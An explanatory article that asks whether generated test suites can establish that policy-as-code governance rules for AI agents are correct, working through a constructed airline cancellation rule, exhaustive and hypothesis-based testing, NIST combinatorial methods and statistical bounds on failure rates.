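# Can generated test suites establish that a governance rule is correct?

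## What a governance rule is and what it means for one to be correct

A governance rule is a rule that a machine applies to each request to decide whether to allow an action. For example, an airline's booking system might apply one when an AI agent tries to cancel a passenger's flight. Programmers have long written these rules by hand, but language models now write many of them, along with tests to check whether they are correct.

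That depends on what "correct" means, which is easier to pin down with a small constructed example. Suppose an airline lets an AI agent cancel bookings under the following rule, the cancellation rule:

```python
def may_cancel(confirmed, age_hours, airline_cancelled, insured):
    return confirmed and (
        age_hours <= 24 or airline_cancelled or insured
    )
```

The customer must have confirmed the cancellation in every case. Beyond that, any one of three grounds is enough: the booking is at most 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, or the customer is insured.

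A request is one input to a rule, and it specifies who wants to do what, to which object, and in which circumstances. For this rule, only four facts about a request matter. Three are yes-or-no, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The fourth is the age of the booking in whole hours, from 0 to 8,760 (one year), which gives 8,761 values. So there are 8 × 8,761 = 70,088 possible requests. The rule allows 26,308 of them and denies the other 43,780.

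Real policies look much like this. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes an airline policy with similar grounds for cancelling. The policy also allows cancellation of business-class bookings, and it bans cancelling a trip the customer has partly flown.

### Rules outside the model

In *τ²-Bench*, the airline policy is a page of prose in the agent's prompt. The booking software does not check the cancellation conditions, so the language model has to interpret and apply them. A rule applied by a model has no fixed behavior, because the decision can change with the phrasing of the conversation or with the choice of model. When code applies the rule instead, the same request gets the same answer every time.

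Policy-as-code means writing rules in a formal language, keeping them outside the AI model, and having a separate program (a policy engine) apply them before the agent acts. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud division (AWS), gives the main reason for keeping the rules outside the model. Attackers can plant instructions in the text an agent reads, and a model does not reliably tell commands from data, so AWS treats the model as untrusted. Its product puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway blocks every call no policy permits.

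Two policy languages, Rego and Cedar, come up repeatedly. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a compiler that translates restrictions on agents into Rego. Cedar is an open-source authorization language from AWS in which any matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule.

None of this makes a rule correct, because an engine will apply a bad rule as reliably as a good one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system for controlling agents' tools, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

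Models write the rules largely because translating prose by hand is slow. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) describe an earlier project in which researchers wrote an 88-rule policy for an agent working with medical records and hand-coded 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues had a model write Cedar from the same 88 rules and covered more of them. AWS also offers this step commercially. It announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) that teams can write rules in plain language and have the service convert them to Cedar.

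The case for generating tests is similar, since a team without time to code 88 rules will not have time to write a dozen tests for each. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) use models for both jobs in *Executable Governance for AI*. One step of their pipeline extracts rules from documents such as the EU's AI Act, and a later step writes example prompts, some harmless and some designed to provoke a violation.

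### From intent to enforcement

Several steps separate what the airline wants from what happens to a booking. The people responsible have an intent, which is what they want the system to allow and deny, whether or not they wrote it down. Someone puts this intent into a written policy, and a person or model turns the policy into a specification, an exact statement of what the rule should decide. The executable rule is written from the specification, and the engine enforces that rule on live requests, using facts that other software supplies. Many pipelines skip the specification and turn the written policy directly into code, so the code is the first exact statement of what the rule should decide.

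Here is one possible error for each step, with the number of the 70,088 requests that would get the wrong decision:

| Step | Error | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent to written policy | The writer forgets to mention confirmation | 26,308 |
| Written policy to specification | A reader misreads "or" and requires confirmation only for the 24-hour ground | 26,283 |
| Specification to executable rule | A programmer types 48 for 24 | 24 |
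| Executable rule to enforcement | The booking system supplies the age in days | 575 |

A programmer can easily misread an "or". For example, a rule might say "allow a cancellation if the customer has confirmed it and the booking is at most 24 hours old, or the airline cancelled the flight, or the customer is insured". The sentence doesn't make clear whether confirmation is required in all three cases or only the first. If a programmer copies it into Python word for word, Python groups the "and" first, so an insured customer's booking can be cancelled without the customer's confirmation.

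The typo does far less damage because it affects only confirmed requests with no other ground, at ages from 25 to 48 hours, or about one request in 2,900. If the age is given in whole days, rounded down, the rule receives "24" for a booking made 599 hours ago, and the booking passes.

Most of these occur in published work. The confirmation clause in *τ²-Bench* covers actions that update the booking database and lists them in brackets, including booking, modifying flights and editing baggage. Cancelling is missing from the list, although it plainly updates the database. The list may give only examples, or the omission may be a mistake.

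The insurance ground has been stated less consistently. The original *τ-bench* (2024) let economy passengers outside the other grounds cancel "only if travel insurance is bought and the condition is met", but did not say there which condition. The later benchmark rewrote the rule as a list and specified that the insurance must cover the reason for cancelling. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) contains a restatement of the airline's rule in strict "if and only if" form, whose insurance line requires only that the customer bought insurance. Although this restatement is more exact than the prose it came from, it is wrong, because it would let an insured passenger cancel after simply changing plans.

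A model can also reverse a rule's meaning. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that uses a language model to extract rules from written policies. One telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a ban on sending a payment request while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send one. In a replay of recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task, the ban would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

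A mistake in turning a specification into code can be as small as one operator. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that should cover customers whose tier is gold or platinum. The rule's author writes "and" instead of "or", and the rule permits nothing because no customer has both tiers at once.

### Three questions in one

"Is the rule correct?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

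The code matches the specification if *rule(x) = spec(x)* for every possible request *x*, where *rule(x)* is the decision the code gives and *spec(x)* is the decision the specification requires. Whether they match is a mathematical question with a definite answer. For the cancellation rule, a computer can settle it by trying all 70,088 requests. When a rule has too many possible requests to try, we can use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true.

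A specification matches the intent behind a rule if *spec(x) = intent(x)* for every *x*. No program can check this unaided, because the intent is in people's heads and may be incomplete even there. Yu and colleagues ran an agent under the airline policy of *τ²-Bench* with no engine checking it, then assessed the same calls under two readings of the policy. If a customer's "yes" covers one change, 66.3% of the calls that changed a booking broke the policy. If it covers a whole batch of changes that the agent has announced, 36.8% did. Yu and colleagues think the wording supports the stricter reading, but only the policy's owner can say what the policy was meant to do.

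*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between these two questions. Its system first builds a formal target from the written requirements, and a person or a model approves each piece. In the run the paper walks through, a model did the approving. A language model then writes Cedar rules until a solver confirms that they meet the target. On 200 cases with independently prepared reference policies, the system finished 197, and all 197 met their targets. Nineteen of them still disagreed with the reference. In all 19, the target was at fault, most often because it required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied.

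Even a perfect rule can give a wrong decision if the engine receives incorrect facts. For example, the age might be given in days when the rule expects another unit, or "confirmed" might be true only because the agent claimed so. If the engine receives *x′* when the real situation is *x*, the airline gets *rule(x′)* instead of the *intent(x)* it wanted.

The source of a fact is therefore important. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule reads the customer's tier from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, and the order quantity from the model's tool call, which can contain anything. Yu and colleagues accept facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, and ignore the agent's statements. NIST, the US standards agency, has published separate guidance on the facts that access rules use. MeriTalk, a trade outlet, reported that the accuracy of those facts is one of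 the guidance's five areas of concern.

### Rules in combination

A deployed system usually has many rules, and the three questions apply to all of them together. Vatsa and colleagues argue that an access control policy is correct only if its rules, taken together, permit exactly the requests they should. Reviewing the rules one at a time can miss errors in how they combine.

An example from AWS has two refund rules. One permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and the other forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Either rule might pass review on its own, but in Cedar a forbid overrides a permit. Together, the rules give gold customers no refunds, because the second rule blocks refunds under $100 and neither rule permits larger ones.

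Rules also interact with the tools they guard. A retail policy in the study by Yu and colleagues required agents to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started. Their compiler catches this defect by checking whether each rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it. But it checks one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass and still deadlock, with one blocking the tool that the other needs. Yu and colleagues wrote a two-rule file with this defect, and their system loaded it without reporting a problem.

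### Test cases, oracles and faults

A test case is one request and the decision expected for it. For the cancellation rule, a test case might be a request to cancel a confirmed booking that is 30 hours old and has no insurance, when the airline has not cancelled the flight, with "deny" as the expected decision. A generated test suite is a set of test cases written by a program, here usually a language model. Engineers grade suites by measures such as coverage (the share of a rule's parts that the tests exercise) and mutation score (the share of small deliberate changes to the rule that make at least one test fail).

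A fault is a defect in a rule that makes it decide at least one request wrongly. The 48 typed instead of 24 is a fault, and the 30-hour test case exposes it, because the faulty rule allows the request when the expected result is a denial. The age supplied in days is not a fault in this sense, since the text of the rule is fine. A test that gives the rule an age of 30 bypasses the booking system, so no test of that kind will find the problem.

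Testers call the source of a test's expected decision the oracle. It can be a person, a specification, an earlier version of the rule or a language model. A requirement such as "at most 24 hours old" is relatively easy to check, but some rules hardly have an oracle. Datla and colleagues had a model judge whether each of the 427 distinct rules that their pipeline extracted from four documents had an objective pass-or-fail check. The model judged that 58.8% did, ranging from 33.3% for the articles of the EU AI Act to 85.7% for the US health-privacy rule. A tester could check only 50 of the 427 rules from a system's inputs and outputs.

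A model used as an oracle can get even easy cases wrong. Yu and colleagues compared a hand-written checker with a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since superseded), on 160 calls from their airline and retail runs. When the judge was given the clauses that the checker encodes, the two disagreed 77 times. The transcripts showed that the judge had the facts wrong in 30 of these, including four in which it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour window. Another 43 were disagreements about how to read the policy, mostly about what counts as confirmation. The hand-written checker was wrong in three, and one stayed unresolved. A failed test may therefore mean that the rule is faulty or that the oracle is, and someone has to examine the case to find out which.

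A passed test leaves the same doubt, but gives no one a reason to investigate. For example, one model might write both the cancellation rule and its tests, and misread the "or" both times. One of its tests might then expect the rule to allow an unconfirmed request from an insured customer who booked 100 hours ago. The rule allows the request and the test passes, although the airline wanted it denied.

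## What a finite set of tests can and cannot prove

Assume for now that every expected decision in a suite is right, and that the cancellation rule passes 1,000 tests, all on different requests. The rule may still be wrong, for the following reason:

1. A test shows what the rule decides on one request, and nothing about any other.
2. The suite leaves at least one request untested. Call it *x*.
3. For every rule that passes the suite, there is another rule that decides *x* the opposite way and decides everything else identically. That rule passes too.
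4. The two rules disagree about *x*, so at most one of them is correct.

A tester therefore can't tell from a pass which of the two rules is in the system. Such pairs are easy to make. If a programmer adds `or age_hours == 5000` inside the brackets of the cancellation rule, the new rule is wrong on a single request, and only a suite containing that request will fail.

With 70,088 requests and two possible decisions for each, there are 2^70,088 possible rules, and one of them is correct. Each test on a new request halves the number of rules that pass every test so far. After 1,000 tests, 2^69,088 remain, and after 70,087 tests, two remain. The typo from the previous section, 48 for 24, affects 24 requests, so a rule with that typo would pass a suite that tested all the other 70,064.

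The best-known version of this conclusion is Edsger Dijkstra's remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ..." He gives the remark as a corollary of an argument about black-box testing, but the remark omits that condition. His example is a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concludes that testing cannot convincingly show the circuit is correct as long as the tester treats it as a black box, and that the tester should therefore take its internal structure into account. In *Structured programming*, he repeats the remark and goes further, saying that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

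The argument has two weak points. Step 2 fails if the suite contains every request. Step 3 is no longer convincing if something known about the rule excludes the rival rule.

### Testing every request

A laptop can run the cancellation rule on all 70,088 requests in well under a second, and if every decision is right, the rule is correct.

Working out the right decisions takes the most effort. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 195 hours, so someone would have to write a second program to supply them, and that program is a specification. NIST's *Verification & Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (2017) calls for this kind of oracle, covering every combination of the variables. In its small example, three users, five resources, two actions and two decisions make 60 test cases. NIST notes that real systems can have hundreds of requirements with tens of variables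 each, which makes the full set too large to run efficiently.

Testing every possible request to the cancellation rule would quickly become impractical if the rule read more fields. If it also read a refund amount in whole cents, from zero to $10,000, there would be about 70 billion possible requests, which would take about 19 hours to test at a million requests a second. With a second field of that size, testing would take more than 2,200 years.

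Even a complete run relies on the assumption that a request gets the same decision whatever came before it. Marie-Claude Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too* (1995), says that assuming internal state has no influence is "far from being a weak assumption". Suppose a caching error makes the code treat a customer as having confirmed if either the current request or the previous one was confirmed. If the tester restarts the program before each test, all 70,088 tests pass. In use, an unconfirmed cancellation with one of the three grounds would go through whenever it followed a confirmed one.

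### Sixteen tests that prove the rule correct

A tester who knows something about the form of the rule can do with far fewer tests. Suppose the rule uses the three yes-or-no facts, compares the age with one threshold, and uses nothing else. The threshold may be wrong, and the rule may combine the four answers in any way at all. In symbols:

*rule(c, a, i, age) = f(c, a, i, age ≤ k)*

Here *c*, *a* and *i* stand for "confirmed", "airline cancelled" and "insured", *k* is an unknown whole number, and *f* is an unknown function that turns four yes-or-no answers into a decision. There are 2^16 = 65,536 such functions for each threshold *k*, and most of them would be absurd as rules.

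Take each of the eight combinations of facts and test it at 24 hours and at 25 hours. That makes 16 tests. If the rule passes them all, it is correct on all 70,088 requests:

1. Consider a confirmed request with neither of the other grounds. The rule allowed it at 24 hours and denied it at 25. Only the age differs between those two requests, and the age affects the decision only through the comparison. The comparison must therefore change between 24 and 25, so *k* = 24.
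2. It follows that, for any given combination of facts, the rule decides every age from 0 to 24 as it decides 24, and every age from 25 to 8,760 as it decides 25.
3. The correct decisions follow the same pattern. Every request therefore has the same correct decision as one of the 16 tested requests, and the rule treats the two alike.

No smaller suite would be enough. The facts and the two sides of the threshold divide the requests into 16 groups. If one group has no test, a rule that is wrong throughout that group and right everywhere else still has the assumed form and passes every test.

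The suite catches all three errors from the previous section that end up in the rule. A rule that ignores confirmation fails seven of the 16 tests, one with the misread "or" fails six, and one with the typo fails only the test of a confirmed request at 25 hours with no other ground. Testing every combination at ages of 10 and 100 hours instead would also take 16 tests, but a rule with any threshold from 10 to 99 hours, including 48, would pass them all.

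The assumption about the rule's form carries the whole proof. Here are three faulty rules that break it and still pass all 16 tests:

| Faulty rule | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- |
| The airline-cancelled ground expires after 720 hours (30 days) | 8,040 |
| The code compares ages as text, so that "100" comes before "24" | 1,547 |
| The code stores the 16 tested requests with their answers and denies everything else | 26,301 |

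The 16 tests can't confirm the assumption, but someone who reads the code can. The cancellation rule contains one numerical comparison involving age and uses no other input. Dijkstra wanted testers to use this kind of structure.

### Trading assumptions for tests

The proof is a small case of a general scheme. Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, argues that a set of tests means little on its own. It has to come with an oracle and with explicit hypotheses about the program, chosen so that

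*hypotheses + success of the tests ⟺ correctness*

The stronger the hypotheses, the fewer tests are needed. At one extreme is exhaustive testing. At the other is what Bernot calls the "lazy" example, in which the hypothesis is that the program is correct and the test set is empty. The cancellation rule has several stops in between:

| What the tester assumes about the rule | Tests that then prove it correct |
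| --- | --- |
| Only that a request always gets the same decision | 70,088 |
| It depends on the three facts and three comparisons of age with thresholds | 70,088 |
| The same, with two comparisons | 32 |
| The same, with one comparison | 16 |
| Only the number 24 may be wrong | 2 |
| It is correct | 0 |

For two comparisons, the tester runs all eight combinations at ages 0, 24, 25 and 8,760. One threshold must be at 24, as before. Wherever the other lies, the two thresholds divide the ages into stretches that each contain a tested age, so these 32 tests expose the 30-day limit. The method fails with three comparisons, because a rule can keep one threshold at 24 and use the other two to pick out any single age, such as "above 4,999 and at most 5,000". Only a test at that age would show the fault. This seemingly small change in the assumption, from two comparisons to three, can therefore require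 70,056 more tests.

Gaudel names two assumptions that testers often make without stating them. A uniformity hypothesis holds that if a program is right on one input in a group, it is right on the whole group. Testers rely on this when they pick one typical case per category. Applied to the 16 groups above, it is stronger than the one-threshold assumption because it assumes that the threshold is 24. The rule with a threshold of 48 is right at 100 hours and wrong at 30, although both ages are in the same group. A regularity hypothesis holds that if a program is right on all inputs up to a certain size, it is right on larger ones too. *Formal Methods for Software Testing*, a later summary of this theory, notes that stating such hypotheses is useful in practice because it shows what else needs a proof or a further test.

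In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked what criterion for choosing tests would make passing them imply that a program is correct. Their paper, *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proves that "properly structured tests" can demonstrate the absence of errors. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), explain the two properties the criterion needs. A criterion is reliable if all the suites that satisfy it give the same verdict on the program. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some suite that satisfies it would reveal the error. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, one passing suite that satisfies it is enough to show that the program is correct. If the program had an error, at least one such suite would fail because the criterion is valid, and all the others would then fail because it is reliable.

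It is hard to know whether a criterion is both valid and reliable. In the typo example, the criterion "test each combination once at or below 24 hours and once above" is valid because ages 24 and 25 expose the fault, but it isn't reliable because ages 10 and 100 don't. "Test each combination at 10 hours" is reliable because every such suite passes, but it isn't valid. Zhu and colleagues report that Weyuker and Ostrand found in 1980 that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program. If a criterion isn't valid, no suite it permits reveals an error, so all of them pass and the criterion is reliable. Zhu and colleagues also report Howden's 1976 result that no computable criterion guarantees both properties.

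Restricting the class of programs gets around Howden's result. Zhu and colleagues credit Budd and Angluin (1982) with defining a criterion as a generator, which takes a program and its specification and produces the test suites that count as adequate. To prove correctness, those suites would have to distinguish the right program from every wrong one. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always give the same output, but this is easy to decide for rules with one threshold.

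Learning theory studies the same problem with a teacher in place of the tester. A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that fits exactly one candidate in a given class. The 16 tests are a smallest possible teaching set for the cancellation rule among rules with one threshold. Like a teacher, the tester has to know the answer beforehand, since ages 24 and 25 are good choices only because the specification sets the threshold at 24. Someone who didn't know the threshold could need 14 tests just to find it by repeated halving.

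### Rules with memory

Some rules depend on earlier requests. For example, an agent may have to authenticate the customer before it can cancel anything. A test of such a rule is a sequence of requests, and since sequences can be of any length, no finite test suite can cover them all. Theorists model such a rule as a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as requests arrive.

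The usual assumption is a limit on the number of states. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) gives the standard definition: a suite is *m*-complete if every machine with at most *m* states that differs from the specification fails at least one test. Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a way to construct such suites, now known as the W-method. Each test brings the machine to one of the specified states. It then applies a run of arbitrary inputs, one input longer than the number of extra states allowed, and ends with an input sequence chosen to tell the states apart. The tester does this for every state and every possible run.

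*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) reports that, for a fixed number of extra states, the test suite grows only polynomially with the size of the specification, but it grows exponentially with the number of extra states. One more yes-or-no variable in the code can double the number of states. The correct cancellation rule has one state, because its result doesn't depend on earlier requests. To exclude faults that need a second state, such as the caching error, a tester would have to try every ordered pair of requests, about 4.9 billion pairs.

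Recent work replaces the limit on states with a different assumption. Testers take a set of input sequences that reaches every state in the specification, and assume that every state of the real machine can be reached by one of those sequences followed by at most *k* more inputs. This allows machines with exponentially many extra states, but it excludes some small machines that a limit on states would allow. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) proves that the W-method is complete under this assumption and extends the result to other kinds of automata.

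### Splitting access rules into clauses

Researchers at NIST have developed a testing method specifically for access rules. *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing of Attribute Based Access Control Rules* (Kuhn, Hu and colleagues, 2016) covers rules that base decisions on attributes of the user, the resource and the circumstances. Kuhn, Yaga and colleagues (2018) define "pseudo-exhaustive" testing as testing every combination of the values a decision depends on and ignoring the rest.

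In the procedure described in *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing*, the tester first rewrites the rule as a list of clauses, any one of which is enough to allow the request. The cancellation rule has three clauses: confirmed and at most 24 hours old, confirmed and cancelled by the airline, and confirmed and insured. The number of conditions in the longest clause is called *k*, which is 2 here.

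Each clause gets one "allow" test in which all the other clauses are false, because a second true clause could hide a fault in the one being tested. The "deny" tests come from a covering array, which is a table of tests in which every combination of values for any *k* attributes appears at least once. The tester leaves out combinations that would satisfy a clause, so every row should produce a denial. For the cancellation rule, seven tests are enough:

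| Confirmed | At most 24 hours | Airline cancelled | Insured | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | no | no | allow |
| yes | no | yes | no | allow |
| yes | no | no | yes | allow |
| yes | no | no | no | deny |
| no | no | yes | yes | deny |
| no | yes | no | yes | deny |
| no | yes | yes | no | deny |

Every pair of values from two columns that can occur together in a denied request appears in at least one of the four deny rows. So if the code wrongly allows requests whenever one or two particular conditions hold, at least one deny test will return "allow". For example, the misread "or", which lets an insured customer cancel without confirming, fails all three unconfirmed rows.

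Testing by hand whether a rule denies everything it should is harder than testing whether it allows what it should, since an attacker needs only one combination the tester didn't foresee. Faults in what a rule denies also last longer. Shen (2023), in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques*, notes that when a rule grants too much, the system behaves normally and nobody complains.

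Covering arrays stay small because each row covers many combinations at once. A row of 100 attributes contains 161,700 different triples. Kuhn and his co-workers need 45 tests to cover all three-way combinations of 100 yes-or-no attributes, and only 57 for 300 attributes. The number of values per attribute is much more expensive. A poster on the same work by Kuhn, Hu and colleagues gives these counts for 50 rules over 100 attributes, with one array per rule:

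| Longest clause | Values per attribute | Tests in one array | Deny tests in all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 2,250 |
| 3 | 4 | 378 | 18,900 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,298 | 64,900 |
| 4 | 2 | 125 | 6,250 |
| 4 | 4 | 2,337 | 116,850 |
| 4 | 6 | 12,085 | 604,250 |

Even the largest of these totals is manageable for a machine, whereas 100 yes-or-no attributes alone have about 10^30 combinations.

The cancellation rule is large enough to show the guarantee's limits. If the code waives confirmation when all three grounds hold, the fault depends on three conditions. An array built for pairs can miss such a fault, and the seven tests miss this one. They also miss the fault of reading "or" as "exactly one of", which makes the code turn away a confirmed, insured customer whose flight the airline cancelled. That code is wrong on 8,811 requests but passes every allow test, because each has exactly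 one ground. The 16-test suite catches both faults.

Ages also cause a problem, because the table has a column for "at most 24 hours" but a real test needs a specific number. An article in LogiGear Magazine explains that most inputs have a very large range, so testers must reduce them to a few values before they can build an array. If they choose 10 and 100 hours, the typo again goes undetected.

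### Are real faults simple enough?

A tester might argue that real faults are simple, so modest assumptions are safe and a rule with a special case at exactly 5,000 hours is not a practical concern. This argument has three common versions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so faults are small changes in the text. The small-scope hypothesis is that most faults show up on some small input. NIST's "interaction rule" is that failures depend on only a few factors at once.

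The interaction rule has the most direct evidence. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two factors caused most failures, and that all or nearly all failures involved six or fewer. In several later studies, tests covering all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

Published faults in governance rules often look small too. AWS's refund rule had "and" where it needed "or", and the compiler tested by Yu and colleagues reversed a condition about overdue bills. In *Vulnerability Hierarchies in Access Control Configurations*, Kuhn (2011) shows that for small faults in access rules, a test for one class of fault is sometimes certain to detect another. For example, any test that reveals a missing condition also reveals the same condition negated in the same clause. An unconfirmed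 request that should be denied will expose a clause that has lost "confirmed" as well as one that has "not confirmed" instead. NIST lists eight such classes in its guide but doesn't claim the list is complete.

However, a small change to the text can show up only under a rare combination of inputs. The misread "or" shows up whenever the customer hasn't confirmed and either the airline cancelled the flight or the customer is insured. The typo changes one number but shows up only when all four inputs take particular values, so tests that cover every pair of values can easily miss it.

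The small-scope hypothesis has mixed results on the same example. Testing every request up to 100 hours takes 808 tests. Those tests catch the typo and the comparison of ages as text, but they miss the 30-day limit on the airline ground.

The failure studies may also be incomplete. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff) finds that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to involve more factors. Those bugs are the most likely to escape detection, so counts of known failures may understate how many bugs involve several factors. NIST itself says that testing every combination of a given number of factors doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The studies also cover software written by people, and language models may make different kinds of mistakes.

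Omissions are a different kind of exception, because even a simple fault can lie outside every test when the rule never reads the relevant fact. Suppose the airline in the constructed example wanted to ban cancelling partly flown trips, as the one in *τ²-Bench* does. The cancellation rule would be wrong for many passengers, but all 70,088 tests would pass because none of them records whether the customer has flown. Gaudel makes the general point that tests derived from a program's structure cannot detect what the program leaves out. To catch an omission, a tester has to start from a specification that mentions the missing fact.

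### When an expected decision is wrong

Every proof above assumes the expected decisions are correct. Suppose the person who writes the 16 tests has misread the "or". The misread rule also has a single threshold at 24, so the same argument proves that any rule passing the suite matches the misreading, and the correct rule fails six of the tests.

The NIST method needs no separate oracle, because the expected answer is "allow" for every test in one set and "deny" for every test in the other. But the tester derives both sets from the written rule, so if that rule mistakenly omits the word "confirmed", the allow tests will pass only if unconfirmed customers can cancel.

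A wrong expected decision does more harm in a small suite than in a large one. In an exhaustive suite, it can force the rule to be wrong on one request, but in the 16-test suite, each expected decision stands for a whole group of requests. For example, one test covers an unconfirmed, insured customer at 25 hours whose flight the airline hasn't cancelled. If that test wrongly expects "allow", any one-threshold rule that passes the suite will be wrong on all 8,736 requests in that group.

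## What passing tests say about how often a rule fails

A suite too small to prove a rule correct can still show that the rule rarely fails, if the tester picks the requests at random. The failure rate is the chance that the rule decides a randomly picked request wrongly. We again assume that every expected decision is right.

### The rule of three

If a rule has failure rate *p*, one random request passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent requests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen *n* passes and no failures can then rule out every *p* that would make such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means less than 5%. The largest *p* that survives is the solution of

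(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees 1,000 passes and no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million passes. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, at least 95% of samples of that size would contain a failure.

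The bound on the failure rate doesn't depend on the number of possible requests. The version of the cancellation rule that also reads a refund amount has about 70 billion possible requests, and three million random tests bound its failure rate as tightly as they would for a rule with far fewer. But a failure rate of one in a million would still mean about 70,000 failing requests.

### Random tests of the cancellation rule

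Suppose the tester draws requests at random, with each of the 70,088 equally likely every time. For each of four faults, the table gives the chance that at least one test fails. In the first fault, the programmer wrote "less than 24" instead of "at most 24".

| Fault | Wrong decisions | Failure rate | Found by 10 tests | Found by 1,000 | Found by 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Less than 24" | 1 | 0.0014% | 0.01% | 1.4% | 13% |
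| 48 typed for 24 | 24 | 0.034% | 0.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Airline ground expires after 30 days | 8,040 | 11.5% | 70% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| No confirmation check | 26,308 | 37.5% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Random testing finds the two large faults almost immediately but is poor at finding the first, "less than 24". A 95% chance of catching that fault takes about 210,000 random tests, three times the number of possible requests, because random draws repeat. A single test chosen at the boundary catches it. In that test, a confirmed customer has a booking exactly 24 hours old and no other ground for cancelling, and the rule should allow the cancellation.

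The rule of three is still correct when the tests miss the fault. A governance rule with the typo that passes 1,000 tests does have a failure rate below 0.3%, but it is still faulty.

### The distribution has to match real use

The bound applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. Testers call the mix of requests a system receives in real use its operational distribution, and for a booking system it is far from uniform. Under uniform sampling, only about 0.3% of requests concern bookings at most 24 hours old, though many real customers change their minds within a day or two.

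Suppose 2% of the airline's real requests come from confirmed customers with no other ground and a booking 25 to 48 hours old. The typo then makes the rule wrong on 2% of real requests. A tester who runs 1,000 uniform tests has a 71% chance of missing the typo, and would then report a failure rate below 0.3%. Testing 1,000 requests drawn from real traffic would almost certainly expose it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that testers had no way to convert results from one environment to another. An airline can sample its own logs, but those logs cover past customers. The mix of requests may change if customers start sending AI agents to cancel on their behalf.

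Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, distinguish testing to find failures from testing to learn how a program will perform in daily use. The same suite seldom does both well, because the first requires unusual inputs that are likely to cause trouble and the second requires inputs that imitate daily use.

They mainly criticize the common practice of dividing inputs into groups and trying one from each. They calculate that if a tester tries one input in each of 100 groups and all pass, the tester can be highly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. They also extended earlier work by Duran and Ntafos, simulating how often random testing and testing by group would find a failure. In one case from that work, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over 25 groups. Dividing the inputs helped substantially only when some groups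 were small and especially likely to fail, which in effect meant that the tester was using knowledge of where the faults were.

The 16 tests prove the cancellation rule correct only because the form of the rule is known. Without that knowledge, 16 passing random tests would support only an upper bound of 17% on how often the rule fails.

### Very low failure rates

For some systems, a failure rate of one in a million is far too high. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. At that rate, the mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

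They make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If the flight system received one input a day instead of ten a second, and each test still took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years. Governance rules written as code often qualify. At a million requests a second, three million tests of the cancellation rule take three seconds.

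As with exhaustive testing, the expected decisions are harder to get. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 8,300 hours to work out three million of them. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that random testing on this scale is impractical without a mechanical oracle. For the cancellation rule, anyone with such an oracle could check all 70,088 requests instead. Random sampling is more useful when a rule has too many possible requests to test them all and a trusted second implementation exists, such as an old system the rule replaces.

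According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What Bayesian methods add

The rule of three doesn't give the probability that a rule is correct. To calculate that probability, the tester needs a prior, a statement of how likely the various faults were before testing.

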